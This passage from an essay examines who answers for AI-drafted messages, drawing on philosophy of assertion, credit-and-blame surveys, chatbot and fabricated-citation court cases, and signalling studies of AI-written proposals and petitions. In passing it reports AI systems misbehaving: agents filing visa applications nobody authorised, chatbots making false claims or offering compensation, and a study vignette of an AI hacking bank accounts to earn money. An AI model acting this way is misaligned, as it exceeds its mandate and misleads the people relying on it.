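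These four versions look the same to the manager, except for the condition about finance. Her company's login system can show whose account sent them, but not how closely he read them. According to Lawfare, online identity checks have a similar limit, since they can establish who a speaker is but not who wrote a given text.

Now suppose the engineer told an AI agent on Monday to keep his manager informed, and it sent the message at two in the morning. If the agent writes under its own name and the manager knows about the arrangement, the case resembles Ludwig's spokesperson who chooses her own words. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* describes real deliberations in which personal AI agents similarly represented the participants. A principal can also endorse in advance everything a system sends. In an example from Green and Michel, a police department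 stands behind every traffic fine its AI system issues. But if the agent writes from the engineer's own account, the manager may be worse off than if he had pasted in a message without reading it, because the engineer may not know a message was sent.

Sometimes an agent's words have no plausible principal. In October 2026 Willison quoted a New York Times report that Anthropic's AI agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a form on the State Department's website. The department processed none of them. A visa application needs an applicant, and Anthropic was not applying for 20 visas. The company may have to answer for what its agents did without being committed to anything in the forms.

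A labelled quotation has no principal either, but the recipient knows it. If the engineer writes "Claude said:" and pastes the text, he tells his manager that Claude produced it and, by sending it in answer to her question, suggests that it is relevant. He doesn't tell her that anyone tested the backup. Recipients often dislike such messages anyway. Carrigan, in *Don't be a meat proxy for an LLM*, quotes the blogger Niklas Gruhn, who kept getting them in reply to questions on Slack and comments on code. Gruhn objects that he can ask Claude himself, faster and with control over the context.

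Gruhn's term "meat proxy" describes a human who speaks for a machine, the reverse of the usual relationship. According to Willison, Frank Allenby had used the idea some months earlier. Allenby's *Meat-based LLM proxies* is about people who feed everything they hear to a model and send back its replies as their own. Allenby writes that you can't reason with such a person because the person isn't doing the reasoning. If the messages were labelled, recipients would at least know this.

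A sender can drift from one version to another without deciding to. Seberger, Datta Gupta and colleagues (2026) use "communicative surrogates" for systems that take over the work of communicating. In *Communicative surrogates and the ethics of LLM-mediated communication*, they argue that nothing clearly signals when delegating that work becomes substitution. They interviewed academic knowledge workers soon after ChatGPT became popular, and the interviewees worried less about whether it was correct than about what kind of participant in communication it had become. The engineer might edit his drafts closely in March, skim them in May and paste them in July, using the same chat window throughout.

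Seberger and colleagues conclude that ethical questions about communication depend on first knowing who or what is taking part. This seems only partly true of the backup message. The manager can hold the engineer to Friday without any view about what Claude is. But to learn what he thinks, she needs to know how much of the message came from him.

### Bound by words he never meant

The engineer is committed to Tuesday and Friday, although he meant neither, because commitment depends on what he did in public. People also commit themselves to things they didn't mean without AI, when they misspeak or sign the wrong form. AI drafting makes this easy to do every day, in prose that shows no sign of a mistake.

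The value of this commitment to the manager depends on what commitment involves. Shapiro (2018), in *Commitment Accounts of Assertion*, compares two kinds of theory. On liability accounts, which he associates with C. S. Peirce, someone who asserts a falsehood becomes liable to a penalty. Dialectical accounts, such as Brandom's, stress the duty to defend the claim. Shapiro finds the dialectical accounts more defensible.

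The engineer can meet his liability for the message without knowing what it said. He can apologise, take a reprimand or work on Saturday to repair the damage. Defending the claim is harder. If the manager asks why he said Tuesday, he has no reason to give, because he didn't work out the day himself. He can check the logs and report back, but that only establishes whether the message was true, and the manager could have asked anyone on the team to do that.

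The manager may therefore have someone to blame but still not know what the engineer thinks. A message is normally also evidence of its sender's views. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) quotes the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who gives this as part of his reason for not wanting AI-written emails about philosophy. The manager would normally take "Friday" as a sign that the engineer thinks Friday is realistic, but if the engineer pasted the word without reading it, he may have been thinking of the end of the month.

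This gap is serious for promises. A promise helps people coordinate largely because the person who made it knows about it and plans accordingly. An engineer who doesn't know that he promised Friday won't book the server room or cancel his day off. The manager has every right to complain when the switch doesn't happen, but she still won't have what she wanted.

### Is pressing send enough?

One could say that sending a message always means adopting it. The engineer sent his manager the message under his own name, and she could only go by that. If he could escape the commitment by saying that he hadn't read the message, careless senders would owe less than careful ones. *Doing Things With Words*, a commentary on Austin and AI, comes close to this view. It holds that if AI text ever binds anyone, it does so when a person forwards it, files it or lets it stand as their own.

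As a general rule this is too strong, because people often send words they don't adopt. A colleague who forwards a supplier's email doesn't make the supplier's promises, and someone whose phone sends a half-finished message from a pocket doesn't commit to what it says. The rule would have to cover only text that a person sends deliberately, as their own, with nothing to tell the recipient otherwise. It would still cover the unread backup message.

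The usual reply is that adoption requires knowing the content. To adopt a claim as your own, you have to be prepared to stand by it, and the engineer can't be prepared to stand by a date he has never seen. Ludwig's account of proxy assertion suggests the same, because it makes what a principal asserts depend on what he intended to convey, or on what follows straightforwardly from that.

Contracts seem to be a counterexample because, as Ludwig mentions in passing, a person can accept one without reading the fine print. But accepting obligations differs from reporting facts. Someone can sensibly, if riskily, promise to do whatever a document says, but their assurance that whatever it says is true is worth little if they have no grounds for it. So the engineer could more easily adopt "We will switch over on Friday" unread than "We tested the backup on Tuesday". He might have grounds for the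 Tuesday claim if, for example, he knew that the tool took its dates from the test log and rarely got them wrong.

What the manager could reasonably believe also matters. Suppose the unread draft had ended with "I also resign from Monday." She would ring him, because a resignation is obviously out of place in the last line of a backup report, and she wouldn't hold him to it once she learned that he hadn't seen the sentence. She could still complain about Friday, because finance has rearranged its week and she had no reason to check the date for the switch, which is an ordinary thing for him to send her.

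A sender who pastes a message without reading it is committed to what the recipient could reasonably take from it, but has not yet fully adopted the message. Adoption can come later. Ludwig suggests that when a principal knows what a spokesperson has said and has had a chance to disavow it, silence often counts as endorsement. If the manager replies, "Great, I've told finance it's Friday," and the engineer reads her reply and says nothing, he has adopted Friday as his own commitment. As Ludwig says of endorsements after the fact, this doesn't mean he intended it all along.

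### Less credit, the same blame

Porsdam Mann and colleagues argued in *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* (2023) that people who use AI should find it harder to earn credit for good results but no easier to escape blame for bad ones. Credit depends partly on effort, skill and creativity, most of which the AI may have supplied, while carelessness can be enough to deserve blame.

Several of the same researchers later tested whether the public agrees. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, surveyed 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. Participants read about Robin, who produced a blogpost by hand, with a standard language model, or with a model fine-tuned on Robin's earlier writing. In every version, Robin skimmed the post and published it. The post turned out to be full of either useful information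 or harmful disinformation, and participants rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100.

Participants gave Robin less credit for using the standard model than for writing by hand, by about 19 points in the UK, 25 in the US and 12 in China. Blame did not fall significantly in any of these countries, and in the UK it rose by about 11 points. A programming error spoiled the comparison with handwriting in Singapore. One American participant wrote, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility."

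The personalised model restored most of the lost credit. In the UK, US and Singapore, Robin got significantly more credit for using it than for using the standard one. *Personalizing AI Art Boosts Credit, Not Beauty* found a similar effect for paintings in two studies with 774 UK participants.

Participants also gave Robin more blame for the harmful post than credit for the useful one, but Earp and colleagues caution that the two ratings used different scales. The drop in credit without a matching drop in blame is better evidence for the asymmetry. The experiment can't show whether skimming a message reduces the sender's blame compared with not reading it at all, because Robin skimmed the post in every condition, even when writing it by hand. A blogpost full of disinformation is also much more serious than a wrong date in an update.

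If colleagues react as these participants did, the engineer has a reason to hide his use of AI. Admitting it would earn him less credit for a clear update and no leniency over a wrong date. Earp and colleagues raise this possibility. Hiding it would also keep his manager from learning something that could have prompted her to ask whether he meant Friday.

People seem to judge the user less harshly when an AI system acts more independently. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. On average, they rated the system's blame at 78.4 and the user's at 45. The user had chosen a harmless goal and the system had chosen the means, much as an agent might choose "Friday" after the engineer told it to keep his manager informed.

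That leniency may not last when the AI can't be assigned a share of the blame. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), many mock jurors blamed an AI system for a harm. When the researchers didn't let jurors assign fault to the system, the blame often shifted to the AI's user or the victim. An office can't discipline an agent either. If the agent's message about Friday makes the finance department lose a day's work, some people will blame the engineer, and others may tell the manager that she should have checked.

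## Do courts, clients and publishers hold people to AI-written words?

Long before chatbots existed, courts had to decide whether people were bound by documents they hadn't read. In the early 1930s Harriet L'Estrange, who ran a café in Wales, ordered a cigarette vending machine and signed the seller's form without reading the small print. The machine soon jammed, and she sued. The seller relied on a clause excluding any warranty not stated on the form, and in *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934) an English court held her to it. Lord Justice Scrutton wrote that, without fraud or misrepresentation, it was "wholly immaterial whether he has read the document or not". Lord Justice Maugham agreed but said he regretted the result.

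The rule protects people who can see a signature but not what the signer was thinking. In *Toll v Alphapharm* (2004), the High Court of Australia explained that people who sign a document they know has legal effects convey to the other side that they have either read and approved it or are willing to take a chance on its contents. A bank can therefore lend on a signed form without questioning the borrower about it.

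Most of the exceptions also depend on what the other side did or could reasonably believe. In *Curtis v Chemical Cleaning* (1951), a shop assistant told a customer that the receipt for her wedding dress excluded damage to beads and sequins. The receipt excluded all damage, but the court didn't let the cleaners rely on it after the dress came back stained. In the United States, under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of contract law, a term in a standard form isn't part of the contract if the other party had reason to believe that the signer would have refused it. An English court held in 1996 that signing a weekly time sheet didn't amount to accepting the contract terms printed on it, because people don't expect to find new terms there.

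Judges make a very narrow exception for people who, without being careless, sign something radically different from what they thought they were signing. In 1970 the House of Lords refused it to a 78-year-old widow who had broken her glasses and signed over her house without reading the deed.

A person can sign an agreement without writing or typing their name. In *Neocleous v Rees* (2019), an English judge held that a footer Outlook automatically added to a solicitor's email counted as his signature on an agreement to sell land. Somebody had deliberately set up the footer, and the solicitor knew it would appear.

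### When a company's chatbot is wrong

The best-known chatbot ruling concerns a misleading statement rather than a contract. On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died that day, used the chatbot on Air Canada's website to ask about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. According to the reply, someone who had already travelled could still claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the reply linked to a page that gave the opposite rule. Moffatt bought full-price tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back, then applied for the refund. The following February an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline didn't pay.

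In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, including its chatbot. The airline had argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it amounted to saying that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal also saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another.

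Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the information was misleading, that the airline had been careless, that relying on the information was reasonable, and that doing so caused a loss. None of this requires anyone at Air Canada to have believed the reply or known about it. The tribunal awarded C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest was interest and fees. The damages were meant to put Moffatt in the position they would have been in without the misleading information, so the tribunal was compensating reliance and did not treat the reply as a binding promise.

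Courts elsewhere have since reached similar results. The two managing directors of Aesthetify, a German beauty-treatment company, are practising doctors who appear in public as Dr Rick and Dr Nick. In April 2025 the company's chatbot told a visitor that they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a qualification neither of them has. In response to two further questions, it gave two more specialist titles, neither of which exists. When a consumer association sued, Aesthetify replied that the chatbot worked autonomously by calculating probabilities, so its answers involved no human decision.

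The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against Aesthetify on 12 May 2026, treating the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct. In the judgment, which the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW has posted online, the judges accept that nobody decided on any particular answer. They reason that Aesthetify had nevertheless decided to run the chatbot and could control what it said about specialists, as the company showed after the complaint by adding an instruction and a keyword filter that stopped the false claims. The judges also rejected the argument that customers know chatbots make mistakes, because many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's. The company can appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

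A Munich court rejected a similar argument from Google. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* reports a temporary injunction over false statements about two publishers in AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results. The court treated the summaries as Google's own words.

In *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper suggests, based on the Canadian and German cases, that courts may be moving towards strict liability, under which a company pays for its chatbot's errors however careful it was. *Moffatt* supports this only partly. The tribunal found that Air Canada had been careless, but the airline had offered no information about how its chatbot worked, and a company with records of careful testing might do better. DLA Piper knew of no similar US ruling by June 2026, but California had already passed AB 316, which prevents anyone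 who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm.

A Chinese court reached a different result when a chatbot made an outright promise. In June 2025 a user asked a general-purpose AI app about a university, and it invented a campus. When he objected, it produced the line "If the generated content is incorrect, I will compensate you 100,000 yuan," as City News Service translates it, and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan, and the court dismissed the claim in January 2026. According to Sixth Tone, it held that an AI system can't make legally binding expressions of intent on its own, and that the developer hadn't authorised this one to do so on its behalf. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, explains that Chinese courts look for fault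 in the provider's conduct, such as failing to warn users clearly, and don't hold a provider liable for an error alone.

Differences in the facts and the legal claims help reconcile these rulings. Air Canada and Aesthetify used chatbots to tell customers about their own services, and the customers had good reason to believe the answers. The Chinese developer offered a tool for questions about anything, and its user could hardly have thought the developer had authorised the tool to bet on its own accuracy. The claims also differed, because a company can mislead someone without intending to, but a contractual promise normally requires that somebody with authority at least appear to have agreed to it.

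A company can supply that authority in advance by letting software make agreements. The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, allows programs to form contracts "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. Singapore's Court of Appeal considered such contracts in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led automated programs to trade at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades, which the court held it had no right to do. To decide whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake, the judges asked what its programmer had known, since no person was involved in the trades themselves. This test is harder to apply to an AI agent built on a language model, because the person who sets it up may not know what terms it will accept, whereas the trading program followed fixed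 rules that its programmer understood.

### Invented citations above a lawyer's signature

A US lawyer who signs a court filing has a stricter duty than L'Estrange had when she signed her order form, since she could accept the seller's terms without reading them. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the lawyer's signature certifies a reasonable inquiry into the filing's legal and factual basis, so a lawyer who signs without checking has made a false certification.

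*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) made the problem of AI-invented citations famous. Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim, and it supplied cases that didn't exist. Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief. LoDuca hadn't written it or used ChatGPT, and he didn't read the cases it cited. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm.

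In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered an immigration brief that cited two nonexistent cases, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder". Mike Singh Sethi had signed the brief, but unlicensed law graduates had written its legal arguments, and no licensed lawyer had read the cases they cited. The firm had a rule against using AI. The court held that lawyers break the rules when they sign and file a false citation, not when they or their staff draft it, so it generally makes no difference whether the falsehood came from a machine or from someone's "own natural intelligence".

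When judges set a penalty, they do ask what the lawyers knew. Sethi told the court that the two invented cases were typing errors and offered real cases with similar names, but those cases didn't support his points. His colleague William Rounds repeatedly denied at the hearing that anyone had used AI, then conceded that it was possible. The court suspended both men from practising before it for six months and fined each $2,500. It added that it might have been more lenient if they had admitted the AI use and apologised when they first corrected the brief. In a Delaware case, a lawyer said he had received a brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. The judge found that he had broken the rules too, but sanctioned only his two colleagues, as Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports.

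Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about such material. It held 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, of which 1,492 were American. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted the US entries involving lawyers and found 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to 12 October. Another 885 involved people representing themselves.

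These totals cover more than sanctions. Charlotin includes decisions in which a judge only gave a warning and some in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved. Among the 587 US entries involving lawyers, Vaquill AI found a professional sanction in 116 and a sum of money in 158. The median sum was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204.38. These amounts include both fines and the other side's legal costs.

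Years of publicity haven't stopped lawyers from filing false citations. The rise in cases doesn't show that penalties fail to deter them, though, because nobody knows how many more lawyers now use AI or how many false citations go unnoticed. In June 2026 a federal judge in Mississippi removed all four lawyers from a case because both sides had filed invented citations. The law firm Steptoe quotes her criticism of their "practice of blindly relying on technology". The same month, an Ontario lawyer had to pay C$31,150 in costs to the provincial regulator. An expert cited in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) says this is the highest such figure in Canada.

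Invented facts are closer to the engineer's "Tuesday" than invented precedents are, and they can be harder to catch, because anyone with a legal database can look up a case name, but checking what a witness said means going back to the record. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that the state's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT made up police testimony. Some courts have responded by asking for an explicit promise to check. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a state rule that requires filings to include verification that their legal authorities exist and that the citations are accurate. Such a rule makes the duty harder to overlook, but a careless lawyer can still sign the verification without reading it.

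Signing a document doesn't always give it its intended effect. According to Charlotin's entry on the case, a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award in April 2026 because the award relied on authorities that didn't exist. The parties to an arbitration are entitled to a reasoned decision, and the arbitrator's willingness to stand by the award couldn't make up for invented reasons.

### A partial refund from Deloitte

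Clients can also use payment to hold writers responsible for a text. In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to review a system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The department published the report in July 2025, and Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that some of its sources didn't exist. According to Paoli (2025) in *Fortune*, the report cited academic papers that nobody had written and included a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment.

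In September, Deloitte issued a corrected version disclosing that the firm had used generative AI. Willison (2025) quotes its opening note, which says the update corrects citations and reference entries "which contained errors". Deloitte (2025) sent the head of the department a written apology on 14 October. The firm refunded just over A$97,000, according to CFO Dive, or about 22% of the contract's original value.

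The department had hired Deloitte and the report was Deloitte's, so the department didn't need to find out which consultant had used AI or what that person had believed. But the refund was only partial, and the department maintained that the report's substance and recommendations were unchanged. That may be true, since a conclusion can be sound even if a footnote is wrong. Even after the refund, though, the false references leave readers unsure whether the authors had read the sources behind their other claims.

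### Why journals won't list ChatGPT as an author

In early 2023 ChatGPT appeared as a co-author on several academic papers. Major journals quickly ruled this out, mainly because authors have to answer for their work. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, for example, requires every author to agree to be accountable for all aspects of a paper.

Daily Nous' *Editor of Ethics Floats AI-Use Guidelines* reprints guidelines by Douglas Portmore, editor-in-chief of the philosophy journal *Ethics*, which he offers as his own opinion and not yet as the journal's policy. He argues that an author must be able to take both moral and legal responsibility for a submission, and that an AI tool can take neither. It can't answer for a paper's accuracy or originality, or sign a copyright agreement. Portmore adds that human authors must take responsibility for each assertion, argument and source,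 not just for having used the tool.

Publishers therefore use "author" to mean something close to Goffman's principal, regardless of who composed the sentences. This holds even though journals list co-authors who died before publication and can't answer for the paper, because those co-authors could take responsibility while they were working on it, and the surviving authors can vouch for the final version.

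Philosophers disagree more about how much AI help an author should disclose. Portmore wants AI-generated text put in quotation marks and even AI editing acknowledged. Brian Weatherson replied that nobody puts quotation marks around a sentence their supervisor reworded. They differ on how much credit an author may take for borrowed wording, but under both views the author must still answer for the paper's claims.

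Portmore's distinction would be useful outside publishing. An engineer who sends the wrong date and then says "Sorry, I used a chatbot" has accepted responsibility for choosing the tool, but not yet for the wrong date.

### Why the backup message won't reach a court

If the engineer had sent the same message to a client that then closed its shop on Friday for a switch that never happened, the client might have a claim against his employer on much the same grounds as Moffatt had against Air Canada. But the manager and the finance department work for the same company as the engineer, so the company would in effect be suing itself, and one lost afternoon wouldn't justify the legal fees anyway. The manager has to rely on reprimands, performance reviews and any rules the company sets for internal messages.

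The threat of liability can still improve messages before they harm anyone. Sethi and Rounds hired a licensed lawyer to read every brief their unlicensed writers prepare, and Aesthetify installed its filter. But both acted only after someone had caught them. HÄRTING, a German law firm, points out that companies will often learn about a chatbot's false statement only after it appears, because nobody can foresee every answer. A mistake also has to be expensive enough to justify paying for checks, which is rarely true of one in a two-sentence update.

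Compensation would also help the manager less than it helped Moffatt. Moffatt had lost money, which a tribunal could order the airline to repay, but the manager needs to know before Friday whether the switch will happen.

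## What can a recipient still infer from a well-written message?

The manager has to decide whether to rely on the Friday date before she can hold anyone to it. She can consider how well the engineer's message is written as well as what it claims. A clear, specific update used to be evidence that its writer had thought about the subject. Programmers complain about losing this "proof-of-thought". Economists have studied similar evidence since the 1970s.

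*Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2024) uses "mental proof" to mean an observable action that certifies a fact about someone's mind, such as what they know, want or intend. People with no reason to lie can usually just say what they think. Mental proof is useful when a speaker might gain by lying and the listener can neither check the claim nor punish a false one.

One kind of mental proof is a costly signal. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained why a student might take a degree in a subject she will never use at work. The degree convinces employers of her ability only because a less able student would find it too much trouble to be worthwhile. Biologists explain some animal behaviour in the same way. Gazelles often use energy leaping high into the air when wild dogs are near, and the dogs tend to chase the gazelles that leap less. A signal can also work when it takes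 everyone the same effort but some people gain more from it. A long letter takes anybody an evening, but only someone who wants the friendship to last is likely to write one.

The other kind is proof of knowledge, an idea from cryptography. A person shows that they know something by doing what only someone who knows it could do. In a good test, someone with the knowledge can always convince the examiner, and someone without it almost never can. "The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems", which founded this field in 1985, points out that such tests are easier when the examiner can ask questions, because a written proof has to answer every possible question in advance. The manager runs a test of this kind when she rings the engineer to ask which backup he restored.

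In a sincere apology, the offender shows that he understands the offence by describing what happened and why it hurt, and shows that he values the relationship by taking trouble over the apology. Wojtowicz and DeDeo observe that a heartfelt apology for the wrong offence fails, and so does an accurate one that seems to have taken no effort. A chatbot can supply both the detail and the appearance of effort. Wojtowicz and DeDeo cite an experiment by Glikson and Asscher in which people found an apology less sincere, and were less willing to forgive, when the writer had relied heavily on AI. Using AI only to correct spelling or grammar did not have these effects.

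A good memo can still be some evidence of thought when AI makes writing easier. If AI halves the work for both careless and thoughtful people, careless people still find a good memo harder to write. But if AI lets them write one as easily as thoughtful people can, a good memo no longer distinguishes the two groups.

### How much a polished memo proves

Suppose a colleague sends the manager a polished memo with a plan for the move to the new system. Before opening it, she thinks there is a 60% chance that he has thought the plan through. From experience, she believes that thoughtful colleagues send a polished memo 90% of the time and careless ones 20% of the time.

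If she received memos from 100 such colleagues, 60 would be thoughtful and 54 of those would send a polished memo. Of the 40 careless colleagues, 8 would. That makes 62 polished memos, of which 54, or 87%, come from thoughtful people. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result:

(0.6 × 0.9) ÷ (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 0.87

If AI lets careless colleagues send a polished memo 85% of the time, they send 34 instead of 8. There are then 88 polished memos, and the 54 from thoughtful people make up only 61%. The manager learns almost nothing about the sender from reading such a memo. Thoughtful colleagues write as well as before, but she can no longer give them as much credit for it.

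A rough memo also becomes weaker evidence that its sender is careless. Before AI, 6 thoughtful and 32 careless colleagues sent one, so a rough memo lowered the recipient's estimate that the sender was thoughtful to 16%. With AI, 6 of each send one, and the estimate falls only to 50%.

These figures assume that the manager knows how much has changed. If she still thinks each polished memo is 87% likely to come from a thoughtful colleague, she will expect about 77 of the 88 to come from thoughtful colleagues, when only 54 do. She will then approve many plans that nobody has thought through.

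She loses much less when the memo comes from a colleague she knows well. If she was already 95% sure that the engineer had thought the plan through, a polished memo would once have made her 99% sure, and now she stays at 95%. This fits Wojtowicz and DeDeo's view that mental proof matters most between strangers, who have no record or mutual friends to rely on. They expect AI to do the most harm to people without connections, such as a student who hopes that a thoughtful email will interest a professor in another country.

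### Cover letters on a freelancing site

Data from a hiring site show a change similar to the one in the memo example, whose numbers are invented. On Freelancer.com, employers post small jobs, and freelancers reply with a price and a short written proposal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies about 61,000 coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024, which attracted 2.7 million applications. A language model scored a large share of the proposals from 0 to 18, mostly on whether the writer had read the job description and tailored the reply to it. Proposals nearly identical to another by the same worker got no points for tailoring. The site also recorded how long most workers took to apply after opening the job description.

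Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, workers spent about a minute and a half on an application, on average. Those who took longer wrote more tailored proposals and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers couldn't see how long a worker had spent, but they could read the proposal. Scoring one standard deviation higher on tailoring improved a worker's chance of being hired by the same amount as cutting their price by $26.

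In April 2023 the site added a button that wrote the proposal. Proposals written with it scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. From late March 2024, a score one standard deviation higher was worth only about $15 to employers and no longer predicted whether the hired worker would do the job well. The time a worker spent on the proposal still predicted this, but employers could no longer judge that time from the proposal. Among proposals written with the button, those that took longer scored lower.

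The proposals' scores varied more after AI was introduced than before, so employers could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one. But they could no longer infer much about the worker from the difference.

Galdin and Silbert then modeled the pre-ChatGPT market and simulated what would happen if proposals revealed nothing about ability. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. This was partly because able workers tended to have higher costs, so they did badly once they could compete only on price. These percentages estimate the effect of losing the signal completely and don't describe actual hiring on the site after ChatGPT.

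Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied what happened when the site introduced the button, using more than 5 million cover letters from January to September 2023. They measured tailoring by how many important words a letter shared with the job description. The link between tailoring and getting a callback, meaning a private chat with the employer, weakened by 52%. It weakened more for employers who had recently hired someone on the site than for newcomers, perhaps because the employers who had hired before knew what letters used to look like.

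Workers who wrote their own letters also lost out. The link between good letters and callbacks fell by 70% for letters written with the button and by 36% for letters written without it, though some of the latter may have come from other AI tools. Employers couldn't see who had used the button, so they seem to have given less weight to good letters in general, as the manager does in the memo example. They relied more on the site's reputation scores, whose link with callbacks grew by 22%. That helps established workers and makes it harder for new ones to get started.

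Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, completed jobs or wages. This is consistent with the simulated shift towards less able workers, because employers can hire the same number of people but choose different ones. The simulation did predict a 5% fall in average wages, which the real data don't show. But real employers still gave some weight to the letters, and the data cover only the first five months after the launch.

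Recipients may still have been able to detect some human effort. Most workers sent the AI draft with little or no change, but when the same worker spent longer than usual editing, the chance of an offer was higher, by about two-thirds of the average offer rate for each standard deviation of editing time. Workers may also edit more when a job suits them, which could explain some of the difference.

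### Better petitions, no better results

Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, found that AI could improve a text without improving its effect. The petition site Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada full access to an AI writing tool in October 2023, eleven weeks before users in Australia. The researchers compared changes in petitions in the first three countries with changes in Australia over the same period. This method, difference-in-differences, removes trends that affected all four countries equally, such as growing use of ChatGPT.

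The researchers estimate that the tool wrote more than half of the petitions posted by people with access to it. The median petition grew from 110 words to about 164, and its language became harder by one and a half school grades. Petitions also became more alike. Independent raters judged the petitions from people with access to the tool to be better written and more persuasive.

Yet the petitions did no better with the public. The share that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, a change small enough to be due to chance, and the share that reached ten signatures didn't improve. Well-written petitions had tended to do better than badly written ones before the tool arrived, but afterwards good writing was a weaker predictor of success, or even predicted failure.

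Corpus and colleagues suggest three explanations, none of which they tested. The drafts may have added polish but no local knowledge, readers may have suspected AI and lost interest, or people who put less work into a petition may have felt it was less their own and done less to share it. The last explanation fits signalling theory well. A carefully written petition used to come from someone who cared enough to write it and would probably also ask neighbours to sign. If so, AI made it possible to produce a well-written petition without that commitment.

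In a second comparison, among people who wrote one petition before the tool was available and another with access to it, the share of petitions that received a comment fell from 40.5% to 35.7%. The tool may not have caused all of this drop, because second petitions also did worse among people who had the tool both times. The study is good evidence that the tool didn't help, but much weaker evidence that it did harm.

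### What an AI label does to an apology

Employers and petition readers mostly had to guess whether AI had written a text. In two online studies with 399 participants in total, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, 2025) told some readers that AI had written the text.

Participants imagined that they and a friend called John belonged to a neighbourhood group planning a fair. In one version, the participant was the organiser and John suggested changes, which people harshly criticised at the next meeting. John then sent the participant an apology. In the other version, John was the organiser, people harshly criticised the participant's suggestions, and John sent a message blaming the participant. For half of the participants, the message ended with the label "parts of this message were written with the help of AI". ChatGPT had written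 every message, so the two halves differed only in whether participants were told that AI had been used.

The 119 people in the first study answered two questions on a scale from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 9 (extremely likely). Would a warm person ever communicate as John did, and would a cold person? The researchers combined the answers into a signal-validity score:

rating for a warm person ÷ (rating for a warm person + rating for a cold person)

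If someone answers 6 for a warm person and 2 for a cold one, the score is 6 ÷ (6 + 2) = 0.75, so the message is a sign of warmth. Answers of 5 and 5 give 0.5, so the message doesn't help to tell a warm person from a cold one. A score below 0.5 makes the message a sign of coldness. Psychologists use "diagnosticity" for how strongly a message counts as evidence about its sender, which here increases as the score moves away from 0.5.

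The score works roughly like Bayes' rule for a recipient who starts out undecided, though ratings from 1 to 9 aren't probabilities. On the same scale, the polished memo scores 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2) = 0.82 before AI and 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.85) = 0.51 after it.

The second study had 280 participants and added a thank-you message and a boast. Participants rated how warm John seemed from 1 to 7.

| Message | What participants' answers measured | No label | AI label |
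|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | Signal validity for warmth (first study) | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Blame | Signal validity for warmth (first study) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Apology | John's warmth (second study) | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Thanks | John's warmth (second study) | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Boast | John's warmth (second study) | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | John's warmth (second study) | 4.08 | 4.22 |

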